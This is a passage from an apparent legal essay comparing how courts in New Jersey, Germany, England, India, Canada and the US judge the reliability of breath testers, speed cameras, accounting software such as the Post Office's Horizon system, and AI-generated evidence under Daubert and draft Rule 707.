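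According to an order by the Supreme Court of New Jersey (2019), over 13,000 of the affected cases had ended in a finding of guilt. Each convicted driver had to seek relief, and the court left open what should happen in each case. A conviction that also rested on an officer's observations would presumably be harder to overturn than Cassidy's. A conviction also had consequences beyond the original penalty, because New Jersey punishes repeat offenders more severely, up to mandatory jail or inpatient treatment for a third offence.

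The court also urged the State to record the thermometer readings by hand in future. In a later appeal published by New Jersey Courts, a defendant whose machine Dennis had not calibrated asked for those records too.

### Germany's standardised procedure

German courts treat most speed cameras as a *standardisiertes Messverfahren*, a standardised measurement procedure. In such a procedure, rules fix the conditions and steps so closely that the same circumstances should give the same result. The Federal Court of Justice developed the doctrine in the 1990s, and the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2023) has restated it. Courts usually accept any model approved by the national metrology institute, the PTB.

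If the officer used a calibrated device as the manual requires, the judge need only state the procedure, the speed after a deduction for error, and the size of the deduction. She must investigate further only if there are concrete signs of a fault. A driver's bare assertion that the camera malfunctioned is not enough. The authority keeps the legal burden, but in practice the driver has an evidential burden.

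The 2023 case began when a Leivtec XV3 laser camera recorded a driver in Lower Saxony at 92 km/h after the deduction, 22 km/h over the limit. The officer testified that he had special training, had checked the calibration seals, and had driven along the road to check the signs. This evidence was enough for a 105-euro fine. Courts can also be lenient about paperwork. *Verurteilung trotz Messprotokoll ohne Unterschrift* (2024), from the lawyers' association Deutscher Anwaltverein, reports that an appeal court upheld a 150-euro fine although nobody had signed the measurement record by hand.

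### What the deduction is worth

The deduction is usually 3 km/h for speeds up to 100 km/h and 3 percent above that. Its effect is clearest near the limit. Suppose the limit is 50 km/h and a camera's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 km/h, so about 95 percent of readings fall within 3 km/h of the true speed. If all speeds in this range were equally likely before the measurement, the chances are as follows.

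| Reading | Chance the true speed was 50 or less | Fined without the deduction? | Fined with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 km/h | 25% | Yes | No (48) |
| 52 km/h | 9% | Yes | No (49) |
| 53 km/h | 2% | Yes | No (50) |
| 54 km/h | 0.4% | Yes | Yes (51) |

Without the deduction, one in four drivers fined for a reading of 51 would be innocent. With it, even at the lowest reading that leads to a fine, the chance that the driver is innocent is 0.4 percent. However, about three in four drivers who are actually doing 53 are not fined.

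The figures depend on how many people drive at each speed. If each extra km/h has 10 percent fewer drivers, a reading is more likely to be an overestimate, and the chance that the driver is innocent rises to about 31 percent at a reading of 51 km/h and 0.6 percent at 54. The figures depend even more on the camera having no consistent bias. If a fault made it read 5 km/h too high, a driver with a reading of 54 would have a 75 percent chance of being innocent, yet his reading would still be over the limit after the deduction.

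New Jersey makes no such deduction at its limit. A lowest reading of exactly 0.080 is enough to convict, and cutting 0.089 to 0.08 still leaves the driver at the limit. The driver's protection against random error comes mainly from using the lowest of four readings.

### The driver's access to the data

A driver who has to point to concrete signs of a fault needs information that could reveal them. On 12 November 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the right to a fair trial can entitle him to information that the authority has but did not put in the case file. He must specify what he wants, and it must be connected to the alleged offence and have some recognisable relevance to his defence. The court set these limits to prevent endless searches and delay. It also accepted the simplified procedure itself, because local courts handle such cases in huge numbers and a traffic fine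 is less serious than a criminal penalty.

Courts have since ruled on which data drivers can request. In January 2021, Bavaria's highest regional court held that the right can extend to the raw data from the driver's own measurement, the sensor signals before software converts them into a speed (Gesetze Bayern, *Anspruch auf Einsichtnahme in Rohmessdaten bei Geschwindigkeitsmessungen*, 2021). Baden-Württemberg's constitutional court (Verfassungsgerichtshof) set aside a conviction because the driver had not been able to see records and data from a PoliScan laser camera. *Verkehrsjurist* (2025), the law journal of the motoring club ACE, also reports a ruling from that state that withholding such information was unconstitutional.

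In a case that reached the Oberlandesgericht Bremen, the local court had told the authority to hand over the manual, the officer's proof of training, the data file with its key, the record of the electronic signs and any statistics file. It did not require the data for all the other cars measured that day.

The PTB argues in *Der Erkenntniswert von Statistikdatei, gesamter Messreihe und Annullationsrate in der amtlichen Geschwindigkeitsüberwachung* that the statistics file, the whole series of measurements and a high number of cancelled readings are all useless for checking a particular reading. The PTB approves the cameras, so it has a stake in their reputation.

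In July 2019 the Verfassungsgerichtshof des Saarlandes ruled for a driver whose speed had been measured by a TraffiStar S350 that did not save the raw data. It held that the right to an effective defence can require storage if the driver has no other reliable way to test the reading and storage is technically possible and useful. Nearly all other German courts disagree. In 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed the Lower Saxony driver's complaint because he had not shown why a right to see existing data should oblige the state to create more. It left open whether such a duty could exist.

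The other state courts have given such complaints little support. In October 2024 the Verfassungsgericht Brandenburg rejected a complaint in a case where the file held only five of the 112 points the camera had measured. The trial court's expert had not considered this a sign of error.

The Verfassungsgerichtshof für das Land Nordrhein-Westfalen (2025) considered the case of a driver whom a Leivtec XV3 had recorded at 55 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, or 52 km/h after the deduction. The trial court appointed an expert, who could not confirm the reading within the permitted margin of error, partly because there were no raw data. The court still convicted the driver and fined him 80 euros. The constitutional court rejected his complaint in March 2025 on a procedural ground and acknowledged that courts still disagreed over whether withholding data violates the right to be heard. Under these rulings,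 a driver in 2026 has a good claim to any data that exist but, outside Saarland, has little prospect of defeating a reading on the ground that there are no data.

### One fault, thousands of cases

The case for approving devices in advance is strong when fines are small. An expert's report can cost far more than an 80-euro fine, and cases would pile up if courts ordered one whenever a driver asked. Germany's Federal Prosecutor General made that argument in the 2023 case, adding that few experts are qualified to analyse raw data. Advance approval also treats drivers alike, since everyone gets the same deduction whether or not they can afford an expert.

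The objection is that approval also repeats any mistake the approving body missed. A deduction can allow for random errors, which differ from one driver to the next, but a design fault or a bad calibration recurs in every case it affects. The Leivtec XV3 camera is an example. According to the Lower Saxony driver's lawyer, later tests showed that it could produce false readings, and experts thought raw data would have exposed the problem sooner. An earlier version of its software had stored many more individual measurements, but an update removed them.

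Individual challenges are a poor way to find such faults, because each driver sees only his own reading. The PTB may be right that a day's measurements cannot settle one driver's case, but large collections of data could still help independent researchers find a fault that affects many drivers. In New Jersey, the purchase contract prevented some outside checking by barring the State from reverse-engineering the Alcotest, according to *The Untestable Drunk Driving Test* (2010), a Forensic Research Group report from Seton Hall University's law school.

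The two systems also responded differently once doubts emerged. New Jersey wrote to more than 20,000 people and relaxed its time limit, although nobody had proved any reading wrong. The Lower Saxony driver's fine stood because his complaint was poorly argued and because courts still accepted the Leivtec XV3 as a standardised procedure when he was convicted.

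## The presumption that a computer was working correctly

Courts trust a breath tester partly because somebody approved the model and calibrated the machine. Nobody does this for a shop's tills, a company's accounting program or most of the other computers whose output reaches a court. Until 2000, English law required a party who relied on such output in a criminal case to prove that the computer had been working correctly, but since then courts have presumed that it was.

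### From proof to presumption

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the old rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. A document produced by a computer was inadmissible as proof of what it stated unless the party relying on it showed two things. The first was that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The second was that the computer had been operating properly at the time, or that any fault could not have affected the document.

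The test was easy to pass. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the prosecution relied on Marks & Spencer's till rolls, which showed no sale of the goods found with the defendant. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a store detective familiar with the tills could prove that they worked, even without technical expertise. But section 69 could lead to long disputes about harmless faults. In *DPP v McKeown* (1997), two drivers challenged their breath tests because the machine's clock was more than an hour wrong. They won in the Divisional Court, and the prosecution had to appeal to the House of Lords to establish that the wrong clock did not affect the alcohol reading.

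The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, recommended repealing section 69 in 1997. It reasoned that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by data entered wrongly, and that section 69 did little about the second kind. It also argued that large systems were becoming too complex to certify, and that a party holding a printout from somebody else's computer might be unable to prove that the computer had worked properly. The Law Gazette quotes its conclusion that section 69 "serves no useful purpose". Most of the people it consulted thought a presumption would work fairly. Parliament repealed the section in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, with effect from April 2000.

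Parliament put nothing in its place, which left an older presumption that judges had developed for simple devices such as speedometers and traffic lights. In its classic form, courts presume that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" unless there is evidence to the contrary (quoted in David Allen Green, *Computer says guilty*, 2023). The weak point in extending this to computers is the Law Commission's belief that errors are usually obvious. Drivers can normally see when a traffic light has failed, but a wrong total from an accounting program can look just like a right one.

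### What each side must show

If a shop's software reports that a cashier's drawer is £500 short and prosecutors charge her with theft, they do not have to call anyone to say that the software was working. The cashier then has an evidential burden, which means she must point to something more than a general remark that computers go wrong. An engineer's note, a similar false shortage at another till, or an admission by a prosecution witness could suggest that the software may not have been working. If she produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the system was working. If the case depends on the shortage, a jury that is unsure whether the £500 was missing must acquit her. The legal burden of proving theft stays with the prosecution throughout.

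The evidential burden can be hard to meet because the evidence needed, such as an engineer's note, may be in the shop's files. Subpostmasters, the contractors who run most British post offices, faced this difficulty. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* says they were neither IT experts nor forensic accountants, and describes the task of rebutting the presumption as "bordering on oppressive". Some defendants do manage to rebut it. The Law Society of Ireland's *Call for review 'computer-is-always-right' law* quotes a Dr De Silva on a criminal trial that ended when a database problem was found to explain the discrepancies.

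### The Horizon prosecutions

From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters regularly compared the cash and stock they held with the total recorded in Horizon. If they held less, the Post Office treated the difference as their debt, and it sometimes prosecuted them itself, as English law allows private bodies to do. Courts convicted hundreds of people.

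Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial in October 2010. She had admitted false accounting but denied stealing about £74,000. The judge reminded the jurors that there was no direct evidence that she had taken any money, and no evidence that she had spent or hidden it. He asked whether they accepted the prosecution's case that Horizon was a tried and tested system in use at thousands of branches. They convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

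The facts about Horizon came out largely because 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office together. In *Bates v Post Office (No 6)* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts many times. The experts had discussed a list of 29 bugs. With one bug, if a user recording a cash delivery pressed "enter" again because the screen had not cleared, Horizon recorded the delivery again each time. At the branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, which gave the bug its name, Horizon recorded one £8,000 delivery four times, leaving an apparent shortfall of £24,000. The judge also found that Fujitsu staff could insert or change branch transactions remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

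Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, which the Post Office resisted disclosing even in this litigation. The Post Office itself knew of some bugs. In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed one that had affected about sixty branches, and a note of the discussion warned that publicity could affect court cases in which branches disputed Horizon's figures. Misra's jury convicted her that autumn without hearing about that bug. Fraser called the Post Office's continued denials "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat".

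In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it, including Misra's. It upheld the other three because it found that Horizon's figures had not been essential to the prosecution. The court held that the Post Office had known of serious questions about Horizon's reliability but had neither investigated them properly nor told the defendants. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office had warned it that Fujitsu's main expert witness had failed to mention bugs he knew about. The court also found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating any shortfall on Horizon as an "incontrovertible loss" and leaving defendants to prove that no money was missing.

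The presumption's own role in this is less clear. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, to the author's knowledge, nobody quoted it in a case against a subpostmaster. It probably had most of its effect earlier, when prosecutors decided what they needed to prove and defendants decided whether to plead guilty.

### Rare faults and rare thefts

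The Post Office's expert in *Bates*, Robert Worden, defended Horizon with statistics. He estimated how often bugs had caused lasting errors across millions of monthly branch accounts, and calculated that they could explain only a tiny fraction of the claimants' losses. Fraser gave the calculation no weight because it rested on unsupported assumptions about the number and effects of the bugs. He preferred evidence of what had happened in particular branches.

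Even if the figures were sound, a low fault rate would not show that a particular shortfall was real. Suppose that, in a million monthly accounts, thefts and bugs each cause a shortfall in one account in 10,000. About 100 shortfalls would then come from theft and about 100 from bugs, so a given shortfall would be as likely to come from a bug as from a theft.

| Cause | Monthly accounts | Accounts showing a shortfall |
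|---|---|---|
| Theft | 100 | 100 |
| Bug, nothing missing | 100 | 100 |
| No theft and no bug | 999,800 | 0 |

The program is right about 99.99 percent of the accounts, yet half of the 200 shortfalls it reports are false. A reported shortfall is about 10,000 times more probable if there has been a theft than if there has not (the likelihood ratio). But the odds against theft were also about 10,000 to 1 before the report, so after it they are about even.

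The result depends on how common bugs are compared with thefts. If bugs caused only ten shortfalls for every 100 thefts, about 9 percent of the shortfalls would still be false, which is too many to convict on the figure alone. If honest miscounting and mistyping added another 200 shortfalls to those in the table, only a quarter of the total would come from theft.

Other evidence can therefore decide a case. If investigators found unexplained money in half of the thefts among the table's 200 shortfalls, but in only 2 percent of the false alarms, they would find it in 50 thefts and two false alarms. Finding it would then raise the chance of theft from 50 to 96 percent. Finding none would lower the chance to about 34 percent, since 50 thefts and 98 false alarms would remain. On these numbers, the lack of any sign of the money in Misra's case should have counted heavily in her favour.

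Repeated shortfalls in one branch are also weaker evidence than they seem, because bugs need not occur at random. A poor connection or a habit of pressing a key twice can trigger the same bug month after month. A subpostmaster who suspected this would want to know whether other branches had the same trouble, but the Post Office's helpline told many subpostmasters that they were the only one.

### The call for evidence and what followed

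In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked whether the presumption was still fit for purpose and how easily defendants could rebut it. It wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of a fraud detection program. It proposed to leave out material that a device merely captures or records, and it put text messages, photographs, video and breathalyser readouts in that category.

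That boundary is hard to defend for breath tests, since the software calculates the result and can get it wrong, as happened with New Jersey's Alcotest. The better reason for leaving breath testers out is that they already need approval under a separate system.

PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British project on AI in criminal justice, told the Ministry that section 69 and the presumption were both outdated. Police and prosecutors now use systems that output probabilities, and a computer can work exactly as designed and still give a wrong answer. This is a strong objection to testing only whether the machine was working.

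*Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (Marshall and colleagues, 2021), an earlier proposal from lawyers and computer scientists, is more practical. The party relying on a system would first disclose records of its known errors, audits and changes. That is much less than the source code, which defendants in other cases have sought. The party would have to prove the system reliable only if those records were missing or gave cause for concern.

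In the House of Lords, Baroness Chakrabarti first tried to restore section 69, with support from JUSTICE, a legal reform charity. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records her argument that the presumption had in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases. She withdrew that amendment in February 2026 and proposed a more flexible one in March. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Keen, for the Conservative opposition, said the need to remove the presumption was "now clear".

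She withdrew this amendment too, after meetings with the justice minister, Baroness Levitt. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters for years, had understood from his meeting that the minister would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation. He asked what would happen in civil courts, which those rules do not cover. Baroness Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" and wanted a fuller review of the presumption itself.

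The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026*. Parliament has thus left the presumption in place, and the promised change depends on the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules. The minutes of its March and June meetings record no discussion of computer evidence. In June, the committee agreed that its rules could not decide whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026). The presumption is also common law. If the same limit applies, new rules could make prosecutors explain their systems earlier and in more detail, but could not abolish the presumption.

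### Would a different burden have helped?

Ministers have defended the presumption mainly on practical grounds. In 2024 a Conservative minister and then a Labour one told the Lords that almost every criminal case uses computer evidence and that a change would cause delay. Kidron, whose speech appears in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026), replied that evidence so common should not be "above the law".

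Chakrabarti's second amendment largely answers the ministers' point, because most text messages and phone records would be admitted without challenge. The difficulty is deciding when a challenge is reasonable. If judges required a defendant to identify a specific fault, they would in effect be restoring the presumption. If they required nothing, any defendant could make the prosecution prove that a phone company's computers worked. The scheme proposed by Marshall and colleagues avoids this dilemma because the defendant sees the error records before having to say what is wrong.

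Arbuthnot also relied on a letter in which the minister described stricter rules abroad. According to Arbuthnot, the letter said that systems in Germany must meet formal test protocols before courts can rely on their output. That is true of speed cameras, but German criminal judges otherwise weigh computer records freely, and a driver finds it harder to contest a reading from an approved camera. The comparison supports testing systems in advance more than it supports shifting the burden of proof.

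A second argument for the presumption is that section 69 did not work, and the history of the Post Office gives this argument some force. Before Horizon, some branches used Capture, a floppy-disk accounting program. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish told peers that Capture was also faulty, that fewer than thirty cases involve it, and that the Post Office was opposing the first to reach the Court of Appeal. He had also spoken of a Northumberland subpostmistress whom the Post Office prosecuted in 1998, and who learned only in February 2026 that her conviction had been overturned. Section 69 was in force throughout the 1990s and did not prevent these prosecutions. Defendants who pleaded guilty would never have tested it, and after *Shephard* a manager who had noticed nothing wrong with the software could probably have satisfied it.

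The third argument is that the Post Office's secrecy caused the injustice. *Hamilton* supports this, since the court quashed the convictions over what the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose. Andrew Green, in *The justice system's role in non disclosure of Horizon material*, adds that the Post Office's lawyers persuaded judges in closed hearings that disclosure would not be in the public interest. A prosecutor willing to hide an error log might also have called a misleading witness to say that the system worked, as the Post Office did at Misra's trial.

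But the presumption gives prosecutors a reason to withhold records, because when the defendant has to raise doubt about the system, a prosecutor who discloses nothing usually wins. If the prosecutor had to show that the system was reliable, missing records would count against the prosecution. Changing the burden of proof would probably have saved few subpostmasters from conviction by itself, but it could have saved many if prosecutors had also had a duty to hand over the error log at the start.

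### The Indian certificate and the Canadian test

India kept a rule much like section 69. Under section 63 of the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, the 2023 evidence act that took effect in July 2024, a party offering a copy of an electronic record must submit a certificate with it. *How Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam Has Transformed Digital Evidence* (Saxena, 2026) disputes the common view that the act merely renamed the colonial statute it replaced. One real change is that two people must now sign the certificate. The person in charge of the device declares that it was working properly, or that any fault did not affect the record. An expert signs a second part, which gives the file's hash value. *Unseen Burden Of Electronic Evidence* (Makhija and Sharma, 2026) connects this expert certification with section 79A of the Information Technology Act, under which the government appoints official examiners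 of electronic evidence.

The certificate protects courts better against tampering than against bugs, since a Horizon report showing the false £24,000 shortfall would still have a matching hash. The only statement that the program worked would come from the person in charge of it, who in a Horizon case would have worked for the Post Office or Fujitsu.

In Canada, the burden depends on who kept the record. Under section 31.2 of the Canada Evidence Act, a party offering an electronic document generally has to prove the integrity of the system that recorded or stored it. Section 31.3 gives three ways to do this if there is no evidence to the contrary. The party can offer evidence that the computer was working properly, or that any fault did not affect the document. It can show that its opponent recorded or stored the document. Or it can show that a business outside the case did so in the ordinary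 course and not under the offering party's control.

This works well for routine evidence. A prosecutor can use a phone company's records without calling an engineer, because the company has no part in the case, and can use messages from the defendant's own phone because the defendant stored them. A party relying on its own system needs evidence that the system worked. The Post Office, which based its prosecutions on its own accounts, would have needed such evidence for Horizon.

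Even so, the protection is weaker than it looks. The evidence need only be capable of supporting a finding that the system worked, which Canadian appeal courts treat as a low threshold. The rule also depends on who the parties are, regardless of who has an interest in the result. If a public prosecutor had brought the Horizon cases, as happened in Scotland, the Post Office would have been a business that was not a party. Its accounts could then have been admitted on the same footing as a phone company's records, although it was the alleged victim and was claiming the missing money.

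## The reliability test for conclusions reached by AI

A program can work exactly as designed and still use a poor method. Judges have faced the same problem with human experts for a century. They developed tests for expert evidence and now apply those tests to AI.

### General acceptance, Daubert and Rule 702

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's refusal to let an expert testify that James Frye, a murder defendant, had passed an early lie detector test based on blood pressure. The court ruled that the technique had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. Under this standard, the judge has to find out what specialists think of a method but need not understand the science herself. This can keep out a good new method for years, or let in a poor one because a narrow profession has always used it. New York, Washington and several other states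 still apply versions of the standard.

The U.S. Supreme Court replaced the general acceptance test in the federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. Since then, federal judges have had to assess an expert's method themselves. The Court suggested five things to consider: whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. Later decisions extended this duty to every kind of expert and let judges reject an opinion when only the expert's say-so connects it to the data.

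Rule 702 now requires expert testimony to help the decision-maker, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of them to the case. Since December 2023 the rule has also stated that the proponent must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement. Furman's committee wanted this in the text because many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight, and it now wants to amend Rule 104(a) for the same reason.

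No rule sets a minimum accuracy, so a judge has to decide how often a method must be right to count as reliable.

### How the Daubert factors fit machine learning

A machine-learning system learns its method from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. For example, a developer might give it thousands of recordings labeled with the speakers' names, and the system adjusts its internal numbers until it matches recordings to speakers well. The developer then tests it on recordings held back from training and counts the mistakes.

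Testing is therefore the factor that best fits AI, but a good score applies only to conditions like those in the test. An article by Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito, collected by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), describes a system that was trained to identify pictures of horses but was responding to a copyright tag that appeared only on those pictures. Another system told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Both would have scored well on more pictures from the same collections. Software updates cause a related problem, because a test of last year's version may be little evidence of how well the version used in the case works.

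An overall error rate can mislead when the evidence differs from most of the test data. Suppose a developer tests a voice program on 10,000 pairs of recordings, each pair from two different people. In 9,000 pairs the sound is clear, and the program wrongly reports a match in nine, or 0.1 percent. The other 1,000 are noisy phone calls, and it wrongly reports a match in 50, or 5 percent. The developer can truthfully advertise a false positive rate of about 0.6 percent, but if the evidence is a noisy phone call, the relevant rate is more than eight times higher. A small test can also mislead, because a program that makes no mistakes in 100 trials could still have a true error rate of nearly 3 percent.

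Peer review is hard to apply to AI as a test of reliability, because researchers usually publish on general techniques rather than the products police buy. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney found little independent evaluation of the AI programs used in the justice system, partly because companies keep their code secret.

The factor about standards assumes a fixed procedure like the one for a breath test. No comparable procedure governs a chatbot, whose answer depends on how the user words the question. General acceptance is hard to apply because it is unclear whose acceptance counts. Computer scientists may regard neural networks as sound in general while forensic examiners reject a particular use of them.

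None of the five factors directly addresses whether anyone can explain the result. Judges normally expect an expert to explain how she got from the data to her opinion, but even the developers of a large neural network cannot fully trace how it got from input to output. Jurs and DeVito conclude that courts should exclude such output because admitting it would mean accepting a result without its foundation.

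Feigenson and Carney would accept good independent testing in place of an explanation. They borrow a question from the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather trust an aircraft that has never flown but has a detailed account of why it is safe, or one that has completed 100 flights but has no explanation. The comparison is persuasive as long as the next flight resembles the last hundred. The husky program had also succeeded many times, and would have failed on the first husky photographed on grass. An explanation is valuable partly because it can reveal such a weakness before anyone has thought to test for it.

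### The English factors

English judges apply a common-law test that requires expert evidence to have a "sufficiently reliable scientific basis". In 2011 the Law Commission proposed a stricter statutory test. The government declined to legislate, and in 2014 the senior judiciary put the Commission's list of relevant considerations into the Criminal Practice Directions, which guide the criminal courts.

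The eight items on the list concentrate on the opinion given in the case. The judge may consider the quality of the data, how safe the expert's inference is, and whether the expert has allowed for the margin of uncertainty in any method she used. The other items cover review by other specialists, where her view lies in the range of expert opinion, and whether she relied on material outside her own field, had complete information, and followed established practice.

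For AI, the English list has one advantage over *Daubert*, because its item on an expert's own field gives the judge a direct reason to question a police analyst who runs a program without knowing how anyone tested it. But the list does not mention testing or error rates by name, although its item on the margin of uncertainty partly covers them. Once a judge finds a sufficient basis, she also leaves the competing views to the jury.

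### Rulings under the existing tests

In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a man charged with murdering three people outside a bar near Seattle claimed self-defence. A bystander had filmed the shooting on a phone, and the defence offered a version that a video editor had sharpened with an AI program. A forensic analyst for the prosecution testified that the new version contained about sixteen times as many pixels as the original. The program had estimated what the extra pixels should show. The editor did not know what videos the developers had used to train the program.

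The trial judge applied *Frye* and excluded the enhanced video because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the technique. The defence could still use the original. The enhanced file looked like a recording, but a machine had inferred much of its detail, so the judge was right to test it as machine inference. The case also shows that a strict test can work against a defendant.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a family trust, the damages expert told the court that he had checked his figures with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. He could not recall what he had typed, say which sources Copilot had used or explain how it worked. The judge asked Copilot the same investment question on three court computers and got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000.

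The three answers differ by only about 0.3 percent, which would rarely matter in a damages claim, and a newer chatbot that runs code for its arithmetic might well give the same figure each time. The stronger ground for the ruling was the lack of evidence in the record that Copilot was reliable, either in general or for this task. The judge found the calculations untrustworthy and held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, and that the court should then hold a *Frye* hearing. A decision at this level does not bind other New York courts, but this one was among the first to set out such a procedure.

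Later rulings depend on how much the expert's opinion relied on AI. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), an expert on the design of a splitting maul (a heavy wood-chopping tool) asked ChatGPT to confirm his conclusions after he had finished his report. The federal judge admitted his testimony, finding "little risk" to a method based on decades of engineering experience. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a federal judge excluded a declaration because the expert had used an AI tool to help draft it and had not noticed that the tool had invented citations.

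Understanding the tool may not be enough either. In *Jackson v. NuVasive* (2025), a damages expert used two commercial programs to score the importance of eight patents. He could not explain how one program worked. He understood the other but could not say why he had weighted all its inputs equally, including the number of inventors named on the patent. The judge excluded his testimony on both grounds. Capra, the committee's drafter, cites decisions like these as proof that *Daubert* works well enough for AI when an expert testifies.

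### When nobody offers an expert

In all these cases a human expert testified about the program's output, and the judge could exclude the expert. Rule 702 applies to a witness who gives expert testimony. If a party instead offers the output with a certificate of authenticity, or through someone who only ran the program, the rule does not clearly apply. That party may then need to meet only the lower standard for authentication.

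In an abstract reprinted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the evidence scholar Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a victim or a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. A judge could still exclude that testimony as more misleading than useful, and most probably would. Bellin would close the gap by treating what an AI system "tells" a witness as hearsay.

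Less obvious cases are more worrying. Police often use Cellebrite software to copy the contents of a phone. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that a plain copy may need no expert, but that an AI tool's conclusions about patterns or relationships in the copied data should meet the test for experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor who has advised on the rule from the start, said that under current law a judge could admit such a conclusion through a lay witness without Rule 702 scrutiny.

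### Draft Rule 707, twice over

The committee responded with a new Rule 707. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. After reading the comments, the committee rewrote the rule.

| | Published in August 2025 | Redrafted in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
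| Covers | "Machine-generated" evidence | Products of artificial intelligence |
| Applies when | There is no expert witness, and a human giving the same conclusion would have to satisfy Rule 702 | The same |
| Reliability | Must meet the four requirements of Rule 702 | The same four requirements, written into the rule |
| Expert | Not required by the text | Ordinarily required to show reliability, with other proof allowed "in exceptional circumstances" |
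| Notice to the other side | Not in the text | Required, in time for a fair chance to respond |
| Exempt | "Simple scientific instruments" | Facts open to judicial notice, such as distances on Google Maps |

Suppose a detective feeds a suspect's messages into an AI tool, which names the suspect's cousin as his main contact in a drug business, and the prosecutor wants the detective to tell the jury. Under the redraft, the prosecutor would have to notify the defence and would ordinarily need an expert. The draft note suggests that the judge examine whether the training data was representative of the people in the case, since slang in the messages might matter. It also suggests examining whether anyone, preferably someone independent of the developer, has validated the tool in similar circumstances, whether the defence could reproduce the result, and whether the defence has received the kind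 of information it would get about a human expert's work.

The note also argues that when nobody can explain a system, the judge should in most cases find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. An expert can overcome this by describing how the developers trained the system and showing, for example through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. This is close to Feigenson and Carney's view, except that exclusion is the default.

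The definition of artificial intelligence, taken from a 2020 federal statute, broadly covers any machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Read literally, that includes a thermostat. A defence lawyer could argue that it also includes a breath tester, which predicts blood alcohol from breath. The redraft no longer exempts simple instruments, but judges could address the problem by taking judicial notice of established devices. Shapiro, for the Justice Department, objected that judicial notice is too subjective to be a dependable exemption. She also pointed out that her department defines AI differently.

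### Arguments for and against the rule

The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the published text without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Opponents of the rule disagree about what is wrong with it. Some object that the courts do not need it. According to Lexvisio, the American Bar Association called it redundant because the existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the Justice Department as writing that the rule "is likely to create problems where few problems currently exist". Shapiro added that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence.

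The redundancy argument is legally weak because the existing rules work when there is an expert, and the draft deals with cases where there is none. Rule 611 lets a judge ask for an expert but does not require her to, and it sets no reliability standard. The department also has an interest in the outcome, since its prosecutors would have to meet the new requirements.

It is harder to judge whether the problem is common enough to need a rule. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases, and Owens said federal defenders are seeing this happen. Defenders have an interest too, but they are best placed to notice it. The American College of Trial Lawyers, which includes lawyers from both sides, endorsed the rule as a way to stop parties using AI to avoid the safeguards that apply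 to human experts.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) makes almost the opposite objection to the bar association's. The Foundation, a free-enterprise law group, shares the rule's aims but thinks the published text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. That was a fair criticism of the 2025 version, which stated how AI output could be admitted without an expert and so might have led some lawyers to save money by not hiring one. The committee's note said only that the standards would be difficult, and "sometimes impossible", to meet without an expert.

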